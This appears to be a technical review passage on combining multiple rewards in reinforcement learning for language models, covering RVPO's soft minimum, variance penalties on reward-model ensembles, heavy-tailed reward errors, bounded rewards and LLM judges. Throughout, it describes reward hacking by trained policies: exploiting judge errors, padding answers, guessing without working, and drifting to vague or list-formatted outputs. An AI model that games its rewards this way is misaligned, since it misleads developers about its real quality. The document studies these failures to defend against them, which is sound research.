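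Even with separate standardization, a high score on one reward can offset a low score on another. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, call this *constraint neglect*. Models with 7 billion parameters that they trained with GDPO scored 43.1% on communication quality in a medical test but only 12.3% on completeness. (Some of that gap may exist because completeness is harder.)

### The soft minimum

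Montero and colleagues, who work at Apple, replace the average with a soft minimum. Their method, Reward-Variance Policy Optimization (RVPO), gives a response with M standardized rewards the advantage

$$A = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-kZ_j}\right) \;\approx\; \mu_Z - \frac{k}{2}\,\sigma_Z^2$$

where μ_Z and σ_Z² are the mean and variance across the response's own rewards. This is the entropic risk formula with β = 1/k, applied to different rewards instead of possible values of one reward, so a larger k moves the result from the average toward the lowest reward.

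Suppose response A to a medical question has standardized rewards of 1.5 for correctness, 1.5 for format and −1.5 for safety, while response B has 0.5 for each. Both average 0.5, so GDPO treats them alike. A's variance is 2 and B's is 0:

| k | A, soft minimum | A, mean minus k/2 times the variance | B, either formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.95 | −1.50 | 0.50 |
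| 5 | −1.28 | −4.50 | 0.50 |

At k = 1, safety has 91% of the weight in A's score, so a small improvement in safety raises the score about 20 times as much as an equal improvement in correctness. *C-MORAL* (2026) uses a soft minimum or a geometric mean in molecule design for a similar reason. With an average, a language model can maximize one easy property by violating another.

### Rare failures and rare successes

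Because RVPO standardizes first, a low score means that a response did worse than the rest of its group, not that the policy does badly on that reward in general. Take 16 responses and five criteria, each scored 0 or 1, and suppose the responses differ on only one criterion. If a single response fails it, that response's standardized reward is −3.87 and the others get 0.26. If a single response satisfies it, the signs are reversed. The advantages before the final rescaling are:

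| Response | Average | Soft minimum, k = 1 | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only one that fails | −0.77 | −2.34 | −3.17 |
| The 15 that satisfy the criterion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| The only one that satisfies it | 0.77 | 0.22 | −1.63 |
| The 15 that fail | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

The soft minimum puts about three times as much pressure on the policy as the average does to avoid a rare failure, but only about a third as much to repeat a rare success. RVPO should therefore be better at preserving what the policy already does than at teaching it something it nearly always fails to do. If all 16 responses fail a criterion, they all get 0 for it, and neither method pushes the policy to improve on it.

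The explicit variance penalty is worse in this example. It gives the only successful response a lower advantage than the 15 that failed, which again violates monotonicity.

### Results on medical questions

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on about 20,000 clinical prompts. Each prompt came with 5 to 17 criteria, and GPT-4o-mini decided whether a response satisfied each one. Training lasted 300 steps, while k rose from 0.5 to 2. Every 50 steps, Montero and colleagues tested the policy on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The table shows averages over five training runs, with the best of the six checkpoints first and the final one second:

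| Method | 3B: best / final | 7B: best / final | 14B: best / final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one overall score from the judge | 0.167 / 0.072 | 0.196 / 0.160 | 0.242 / 0.143 |
| GRPO, weighted sum of criteria | 0.179 / 0.064 | 0.213 / 0.035 | 0.232 / 0.039 |
| GDPO | 0.178 / 0.111 | 0.192 / 0.022 | 0.207 / 0.042 |
| Hard minimum | 0.180 / 0.136 | 0.190 / 0.041 | 0.243 / 0.157 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.172 / 0.023 | 0.215 / 0.160 | 0.222 / 0.153 |
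| RVPO | 0.180 / 0.154 | 0.214 / 0.152 | 0.254 / 0.217 |

In an earlier abstract, Montero and colleagues reported 0.261 for RVPO and 0.215 for GDPO at 14B. The October 2026 revision gives 0.254 and 0.207, with standard deviations of 0.017 and 0.032 across runs. At 3B the best scores are nearly equal. RVPO's advantage is much clearer at the end of training, when it leads GDPO by 0.043, 0.130 and 0.175 at the three sizes. One would expect this from a method that mainly preserves existing strengths, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

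Asking the judge for a single overall score gave results closer to RVPO's. This method's final score was slightly higher than RVPO's at 7B, and its best score was only 0.012 lower at 14B. Splitting the reward into many criteria was therefore not clearly better, at least by best checkpoints.

The explicit variance penalty did about as well as RVPO at 7B, but its final score was only 0.023 at 3B. Montero and colleagues had chosen its coefficient at 7B and kept it for the other sizes. They attribute its sensitivity to the quadratic penalty growing without limit, whereas the soft minimum never falls below the lowest reward. The penalty on rare successes may also have hurt the smallest model most, if that model satisfied difficult criteria less often.

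They also chose RVPO's k at 7B, using HealthBench itself, so the 7B comparison favors RVPO over GDPO, which has no such coefficient. In the single run used for selection, RVPO ended at 0.204, well above its five-run average of 0.152. The results at 3B and 14B are fairer tests because they reused the 7B setting for k. But the selection runs suggest that k matters a lot. When k rose from 1 to 2 during training, instead of from 0.5 to 2, the final score was 0.000.

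GDPO was also at a disadvantage because it didn't account for the criteria's priorities. The training data give essential criteria a weight of 1 and optional ones 0.3, but standardizing a reward cancels any weight applied beforehand. When Montero and colleagues applied the weights after standardization, GDPO's final score at 7B rose from 0.026 to 0.213, slightly above RVPO's 0.204. These are single runs, but they suggest a weighted average might achieve much of RVPO's improvement. Applying the same weights to RVPO made it worse.

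In science, the methods performed about equally on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 difficult questions, with one run per method.

### Tool calls

Montero and colleagues also trained models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call software tools, using one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. At 1.5B, GRPO's format reward didn't start to improve until about step 25. GDPO improved sooner but didn't reach full compliance. RVPO, with k = 1, learned the format faster than GDPO and varied less between runs.

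The methods reached nearly the same final accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a public benchmark. RVPO and GDPO both scored 71.9% at 1.5B, and RVPO scored 80.4% to GDPO's 80.7% at 3B, averaged over five runs. The explicit penalty scored 71.3% at 1.5B and 81.4% at 3B. With only two rewards, the penalty's main benefit was therefore faster learning of the format.

### Rewards that are wrong

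RVPO reduces one kind of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its total reward by doing well on easy objectives while failing others. It cannot detect that a reward is wrong. If a judge wrongly raises all five standardized rewards of a response by 1, their variance stays the same, and both the soft minimum and the average rise by 1.

GPT-4o-mini does make such errors. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used it as the judge while training a 7-billion-parameter model on medical prompts with GRPO. At each checkpoint, three stronger models checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly counted as satisfied. The share they unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a more accurate judge, the score kept rising to the end.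 Judge errors may therefore also explain part of the late decline in Montero and colleagues' experiment, which used the same judge for RVPO and GDPO.

The soft minimum limits the damage from one signal that scores too high, just as entropic risk limits the influence of one reward model that scores a response far too high. A broken signal that scores low is more harmful because the soft minimum gives it extra weight.

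Montero and colleagues tested this by corrupting the criterion that was consistently weakest in their 3B medical runs. They flipped its label at random, or only changed passes to failures, and measured its weight relative to an equal share:

| Corruption | RVPO | Hard minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| 25% of labels flipped | 1.12 | 1.70 |
| 50% of labels flipped | 1.19 | 2.10 |
| 25% of passes changed to failures | 1.06 | 1.17 |

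At 50%, the labels are pure noise, yet the criterion's weight still increases, though much less under RVPO than under the hard minimum. HealthBench scores changed by at most 0.008 in either direction, which is too little to detect an effect with five runs per condition. Each prompt has at least five criteria, so most of the training signal was still intact.

Without corruption (first row), RVPO gave the weakest criterion about the same weight as the others, so it did not prioritize improving that criterion. Standardization is a likely reason, because failing a criterion that most responses fail produces only a mildly negative score. Random flips make about half the responses pass, which lowers the standardized score of a failure to about −1.

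The flips were independent of the responses' content, so the policy couldn't learn to exploit them. Montero and colleagues note that the test doesn't cover a judge whose errors depend on some feature of the response. The policy could exploit a criterion that wrongly rewards length, for example.

### When one reward matters most

Problems can also arise when every reward measures what it should. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. They measured how often at least one of four answers was correct:

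| Reward | Problems solved | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Average of both | 22.0% | 9 |
| Both, standardized separately | 21.7% | 9 |
| Lower of the two | 21.9% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

With the first three ways of combining the rewards, the policy learned to guess without showing its work. Taking the lower reward didn't help, because a long correct solution then earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a short guess earns 1 if it is right. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked much better. Liu, Dong and colleagues found a similar benefit with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 4,000-token limit, where this condition raised GDPO's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition from 53.1% to 57.7%.

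Li, Woo and colleagues didn't test RVPO, but its formula suggests it could make this failure worse. Suppose 95% of the answers in a large group are short and 20% are correct. With k = 1, RVPO gives a long correct answer −3.67 and a short wrong one −0.20. Averaging gives them −1.18 and −0.14. Because long answers are rare in this group, the soft minimum penalizes the long answer's length heavily and gives almost no weight to its correctness.

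## Errors that a variance penalty misses, and what caution costs

Penalizing variance reduces reward hacking only if responses with wrong rewards also have uncertain ones. Suppose five reward models score an honest answer worth 1 and a padded answer worth 0, and all five overrate padding by 3:

| Answer | True reward | Five scores | Mean | Variance | Mean minus 0.5 times the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
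| Honest | 1 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Padded, without the shared error | 0 | −0.2, −0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Padded, with the shared error | 0 | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.02 | 2.99 |

The shared error raises the padded answer's mean by 3 and leaves its variance at 0.02, the same as the honest answer's, so no value of λ would put the honest answer first. The minimum, CVaR and entropic risk don't help either, because adding 3 to every score raises all three measures by 3.

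An ensemble can reveal the error if just one of its models lacks the bias. If the padded answer's scores are 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0, their variance is 1.44, and the honest answer ranks first once λ exceeds about 1. Ranking answers by their minimum score puts the honest answer first without any tuning. An ensemble's value therefore depends on whether its members make different mistakes.

### Reward models from separate pretraining runs

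Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much it matters whether the reward models in an ensemble share a pretraining run. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. Some ensembles combine five reward models from one pretraining run, and others combine one from each run.

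Two of the tasks, TL;DR summarization and helpful dialogue, used reward models trained on human comparisons. In the remaining task, XSum/NLI, a policy summarized news articles, and the reward came from a classifier that judged whether the article supported the summary. The team combined the five scores by taking their mean, median, minimum, or mean minus one standard deviation. For the comparison-based models, a small training penalty on the sum of each pair's scores removed the arbitrary offsets.

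The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with standard deviations below one percentage point, but their scores diverged once a policy searched for high-scoring outputs. With the 3-billion-parameter models on TL;DR, best-of-64 sampling raised the average score by 2.21 as measured by the model that picked the summaries, 1.96 by other models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 by models from different runs. So models from one run share some errors that models from other runs don't. This comparison would not reveal an error common to all 25.

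The next table shows how often the chosen response beat one from the starting policy, for ensembles of 3-billion-parameter models. The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences:

| Combination | TL;DR, same pretraining | TL;DR, separate pretraining | Dialogue, same pretraining | Dialogue, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
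| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

A single reward model had a win rate of 85.3% on TL;DR and 77.9% on dialogue. Every ensemble did better. Separate pretraining improved every aggregation method on both tasks, and the plain mean was the best method with or without it. With the smallest models on TL;DR, though, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean helped slightly, raising the win rate from 72.1% to 73.1% with separate pretraining.

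PPO was a harder test because it moved the policy much further. The table shows the average reward of the trained policy according to the larger model, at the weakest KL penalty tried for each size:

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Same pretraining: mean | Same pretraining: mean minus SD | Separate pretraining: mean | Separate pretraining: mean minus SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, 220 million | −0.35 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.64 |
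| Dialogue, 3 billion | 2.25 | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.65 | 2.69 |
| TL;DR, 220 million | −1.78 | −1.31 | −1.19 | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.17 | 2.37 | 2.40 |

Subtracting the standard deviation raised the reward in four of the eight comparisons and lowered it in the other four. Separate pretraining raised it in all eight, though only slightly in one. With the smallest reward models, no ensemble prevented overoptimization. In dialogue, for example, reducing the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the best ensemble's result from 1.75 to 1.22.

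Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on the preference data, to evaluate the policies trained with the largest reward models. Its ratings also favored the ensembles, but they revealed more reward hacking than the T5 judge's ratings did, probably because the T5 judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models. On XSum/NLI, ensembles helped only a little, and separate pretraining made hardly any difference.

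### Hacks that every member rewarded

To look for behaviors that policies had learned during training, the team then compared policies trained on the mean of a separately pretrained ensemble with policies trained on its individual members.

In dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. In the preference data, only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers had this format. On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post, although annotators had preferred only slightly longer summaries. On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and dropped their numbers, since a vague summary is less likely to contradict the article.

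These runs used the mean, so they don't directly show what a penalty would have done. A penalty might have reduced the lists, because two members rewarded them less, but it would probably have done little about the short, vague summaries, which all the members rewarded. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble estimates uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimates it far from the training data, where the policy can end up during training.

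A judge with different training can catch some of these errors, as the stronger models did in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiment. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested an 8-billion-parameter reward model on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs answers to expose biases toward style. On the hardest pairs, the reward model was right 44.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before giving a verdict, was right 78.9% of the time. So on at least 34% of these pairs, DeepSeek-R1 was right and the reward model was wrong. Such a judge may still have its own biases, which a policy trained against it could exploit.

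### Heavy-tailed errors

The size of the errors matters as well as their overlap. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X>x)=\infty \quad\text{for every } t>0$$

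Their main theorem assumes that the proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the starting policy. For any target M and any ε > 0, there is then a policy with an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the starting policy below ε. In this case, a KL penalty places no limit on the proxy reward.

The proof constructs such a policy. It picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t, which lifts the average reward by at least about c. The KL divergence is at most about

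$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\Pr(U>t)}$$

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases. Suppose the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, and c is 10:

| Threshold t | Original probability of exceeding t | New probability | KL divergence | Gain in average proxy reward | Largest gain for a normal distribution (SD 1) at the same divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
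| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 15 | 0.07 |

In the second row, the policy behaves almost exactly like the original one, except that one response in 10,000 gets an enormous reward. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average must return to the starting level as the divergence goes to zero. The proxy reward can therefore be arbitrarily high while the true reward hasn't improved.

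The theorem applies to language models because adding a token has a predictable effect and the reward depends only on the finished text. It doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward. But it shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would increase both the reward and the divergence. More hopefully, they also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL coefficient shrinks to zero.

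To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for the token sequences that Starling scored highest. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 from the Llama model but would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This is far from the catastrophic case, although a better search might find higher scores.

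Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, so heavy-tailed errors probably don't explain the overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think it probably happened because errors and true reward aren't independent. For example, padding may earn a response undeserved reward and also make it worse. Heavy tails remain a concern for future rewards, particularly those based on quantities like profit.

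Whether a variance penalty would protect against heavy-tailed errors depends on how the spread across reward models grows with the error. If the standard deviation is half the overestimate e, a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 leaves e − e²/8, which never exceeds 2. Subtracting one standard deviation instead leaves e/2, which is still heavy-tailed. If the reward models share the overestimate, the spread doesn't grow and neither penalty limits the overestimate.

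Variance can also be a poor measure of the uncertainty about a single response. If the probability of an error larger than x falls as 1/x² or more slowly, the variance is infinite. The sample variance of five scores is still finite, but it depends mostly on whether one of them is extreme. If the probability falls as 1/x³, the variance is finite, but estimates of it are erratic because the fourth moment is infinite. Hahami and colleagues recommend CVaR for heavy-tailed rewards. CVaR needs only a finite average in the low tail, whereas the exponential in entropic risk has an infinite average if that tail is heavy.

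### Good answers that look unfamiliar

Reward models also disagree about good responses that are unlike their training data. Suppose five models score a new style of explanation 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and its true reward is 4. A familiar style has a true reward of 2.5, a mean score of 2.5 and a variance of 0.05. With λ = 1, the penalized score is 4 − 2 = 2 for the new style and 2.5 − 0.05 = 2.45 for the familiar one. The policy therefore learns the familiar style and gives up 1.5 in true reward.

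The mistake can persist through retraining. Developers who retrain a reward model often collect comparisons of the current policy's responses. If the penalty has made the new style rare, few comparisons will include it, and the reward model's uncertainty about it will stay high. A variance penalty therefore works against exploration, which would try uncertain responses to find out whether they are good.

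This may partly explain why subtracting the standard deviation lowered the best-of-32 win rate by 1.7 to 1.9 points in Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue test. In other settings, the loss will depend on how often uncertain responses are good.

### Too little variance between responses

A penalty can also slow down training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study *reward variance*, the variance of the reward across a policy's own responses to a prompt:

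$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

This variance comes from the policy's own sampling. It measures how much the reward differs among the responses the policy is likely to give, and it can be large or small regardless of how certain the rewards are.

Suppose a policy gives answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise, and their rewards differ by g. The policy gradient is then proportional to p(1−p)g, and the reward variance is p(1−p)g². Shrinking g from 2 to 0.2 makes the gradient ten times smaller, even though the reward still ranks the answers correctly.

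Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models trained by policy gradient. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where π₀ is the starting policy. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but the experiments used ordinary sampled gradients.

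In the main experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained on several proxy reward models, with another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. One proxy ranked every pair exactly as ArmoRM did but had much smaller gaps between good and bad responses. On a common scale, its reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other proxies, which ranked only 59 to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. Training on the perfectly accurate proxy still raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones.

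Training on some proxies even beat training on ArmoRM itself in the first couple of epochs. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the proxies and could decline. Low reward variance therefore slows training, while ranking errors limit how good the policy can become. In best-of-n sampling, which uses only the ranking, a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal whatever its reward variance.

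A variance penalty changes reward variance in a way that basic algebra can describe. If a response has mean score μ and uncertainty σ², then across the policy's responses

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mu-\lambda\sigma^2)=\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\sigma^2)-2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(\mu,\sigma^2)$$

If all responses are equally uncertain, the penalty doesn't change the variance of the reward across responses. It reduces that variance when high-scoring responses tend to be more uncertain and λ isn't too large. Suppose the long necklace answer has a mean of 2 and a variance of 3, the short one has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.2, and the policy gives each half the time. With λ = 0.5, their scores become 0.5 and 0.4, and the reward variance across the two answers drops from 0.56 to 0.0025, so the policy learns very slowly from this prompt. With λ = 2, the scores would be −4 and 0.1, and the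 policy would learn quickly to give the short answer.

Razin and colleagues add that combining several reward models may make very low reward variance less likely, because one model may score responses differently when another scores them alike. GRPO also counteracts low reward variance by dividing by the group's standard deviation.

### Bounded rewards

A simpler defense limits how much any response can gain from a high score. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference As Reward (PAR). It compares each response with M reference responses from the starting policy and uses

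$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(m)}\big)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function. This is the reward model's predicted probability that the response beats a reference, so it lies between 0 and 1. The slope is steepest when the two scores are equal, at 0.25. It falls to 0.045 at a lead of 3 and 0.0025 at a lead of 6. The policy therefore learns quickly at first and gains little from pushing its score ever higher.

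PAR doesn't correct the shared overestimate. Against a reference that scores 0, it changes the honest answer's score from 1 to 0.73 and the padded answer's from 3 to 0.95. The padded answer still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from 2 to 0.22. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the padded answer over the honest one by 9, compared with 485 million under the raw scores.

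The main experiment trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO for one epoch. Fu and colleagues compared PAR with ordinary PPO and seven other defenses. The win rates below are against the starting policy on AlpacaEval, with a correction for length and DeepSeek-V3 as judge. MT-Bench scores dialogue from 1 to 10:

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
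| Starting policy | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unchanged reward | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| ODIN: separate output for length | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Regularized reward model | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |
| Standardized by running mean and SD | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipped to within one SD of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid of the lead over a reference score | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
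| WARM: five reward models with averaged weights | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Rescaling by the minimum and maximum also keeps rewards between 0 and 1, and it came within four points of PAR, so most of PAR's benefit may come from the fixed range rather than the shape of the sigmoid. Clipping evidently isn't enough if the limits rise with the policy's average score. WARM's result suggests that averaging can help even without a penalty for disagreement.

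The collapse to 0.1% makes the unchanged reward a weak baseline. The KL coefficient in this comparison was only 0.005, and in a separate test, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate of ordinary PPO. The figures all come from the end of training, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR adds little to the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main advantage is that the policy stays good for longer, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

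In further tests, PAR prevented a collapse with two larger models, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, while Qwen3-4B didn't collapse with either reward. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no value function. This supports the team's explanation that very large rewards make PPO's value function hard to train. Their theorem on the variance of returns adds little, because its upper bound is one million at their discount factor of 0.999.

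Two of the authors compared 200 of the PAR policy's answers with reference answers. One preferred the policy's answer in 70.0% of cases and the other in 71.5%. GPT-5-nano, the automatic judge in these further tests, preferred it in 68.5%. The similar rates support the judge's verdicts on PAR but don't show how PAR compares with the other defenses.

A bounded reward can itself be wrong. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit. If its designers clip the reward, the agent has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

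### Sending uncertain cases to a judge

A developer can also use uncertainty to decide when to ask for a better opinion. Xu, Lu and colleagues trained a reward model that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the difference in reward, so arbitrary offsets don't affect its uncertainty. The uncertainty comes from

$$u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}$$

where φ is a set of features of the pair, Σ is the posterior covariance of their weights, and λ here is a scaling factor. The method, SNGP, resembles a Bayesian last layer but also constrains the network so that pairs unlike the training data keep distinct features. Pairs with u above a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, which picks a winner or declares a tie. The uncertainty is meant to reflect only a lack of data, since a judge can't settle a real difference in taste.

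On RM-Bench, the reward model alone was right 68.0% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 alone 88.1%. Sending DeepSeek-R1 the 44% of pairs with the most uncertain rewards gave 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for the same number of random pairs, which is direct evidence that uncertainty helps to find errors. But on the hardest pairs, where the reward model did worse than chance, sending the uncertain 44% gave only 60% of the improvement available from sending every pair. The reward model was evidently confident about many of the remaining errors.

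Uncertain pairs also took the judge longer. On RewardBench, judging the most uncertain 24% of pairs took 540 seconds and gave an accuracy of 90.6%. Judging a random 42% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%, so choosing pairs by uncertainty still gave higher accuracy for the same judging time.

The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on about 20,000 prompts:

| Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
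|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 25.4% |
| Most uncertain, 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| Random, 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Most uncertain, 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% |
| Random, 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% |

The gains are small, and the results table has no error bars. The policy with 6.4% random judging did worse on Arena-Hard than the one with no judge, which suggests that differences of about a point may be noise.

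Unlike a variance penalty, this method can raise the reward of a good unfamiliar response. It also treats the judge's verdicts as nearly certain. If a verdict stands for a probability of 99%, it adds a reward gap of 4.6, while a reward model that is 88% sure adds a gap of 2, so a judge's error on an uncertain pair can affect the policy more than an ordinary error of the reward model.

### Replies in defense of the penalty

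No coefficient can make a variance penalty effective when the spread of reward estimates is nearly the same for good and bad responses. In defense of variance penalties, Eisenstein and colleagues always subtracted exactly one standard deviation, and didn't tune the coefficient or test a penalty on the variance itself. Coste and colleagues also found a benefit beyond averaging in PPO.

Another reply is that the uncertainty estimate, not the objective, is at fault for missing shared errors. Hahami and colleagues agree that a pessimistic reward is only as informative as the distribution behind it. Estimates that account for distance from the training data may do better than ensembles. SNGP's uncertainty was higher on both benchmarks than on data similar to the reward model's training data, and its accuracy fell as the uncertainty rose. Scaling up an ensemble's variance would not be enough. In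 the padding example, multiplying the variance of 0.02 by ten raises the penalty at λ = 0.5 to only 0.1, while the error is 3.

Defenders can also point out that knowing the variance helps a great deal when some scores are noisier than others. In an extreme example from Kwa and colleagues, true rewards follow a standard normal distribution, and only responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have errors in their scores. These errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. Selecting ever higher scores eventually brings the average true reward back to 0, even though the errors have light tails.

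Slower learning may also be acceptable if the policy would otherwise quickly learn from errors in the reward. A developer can train for longer, and slow learning isn't a problem in best-of-n sampling.

Finally, a bounded reward treats a lead of 3 the same whether it rests on thousands of comparisons or none, so an uncertainty estimate can still add information. A developer can combine the two by applying the sigmoid to each reward model's score before averaging. If the reference scores 0, a response with scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0 then gets 0.86, compared with 0.92 if the developer averages first. A response that all five models score 3 gets 0.95 either way.
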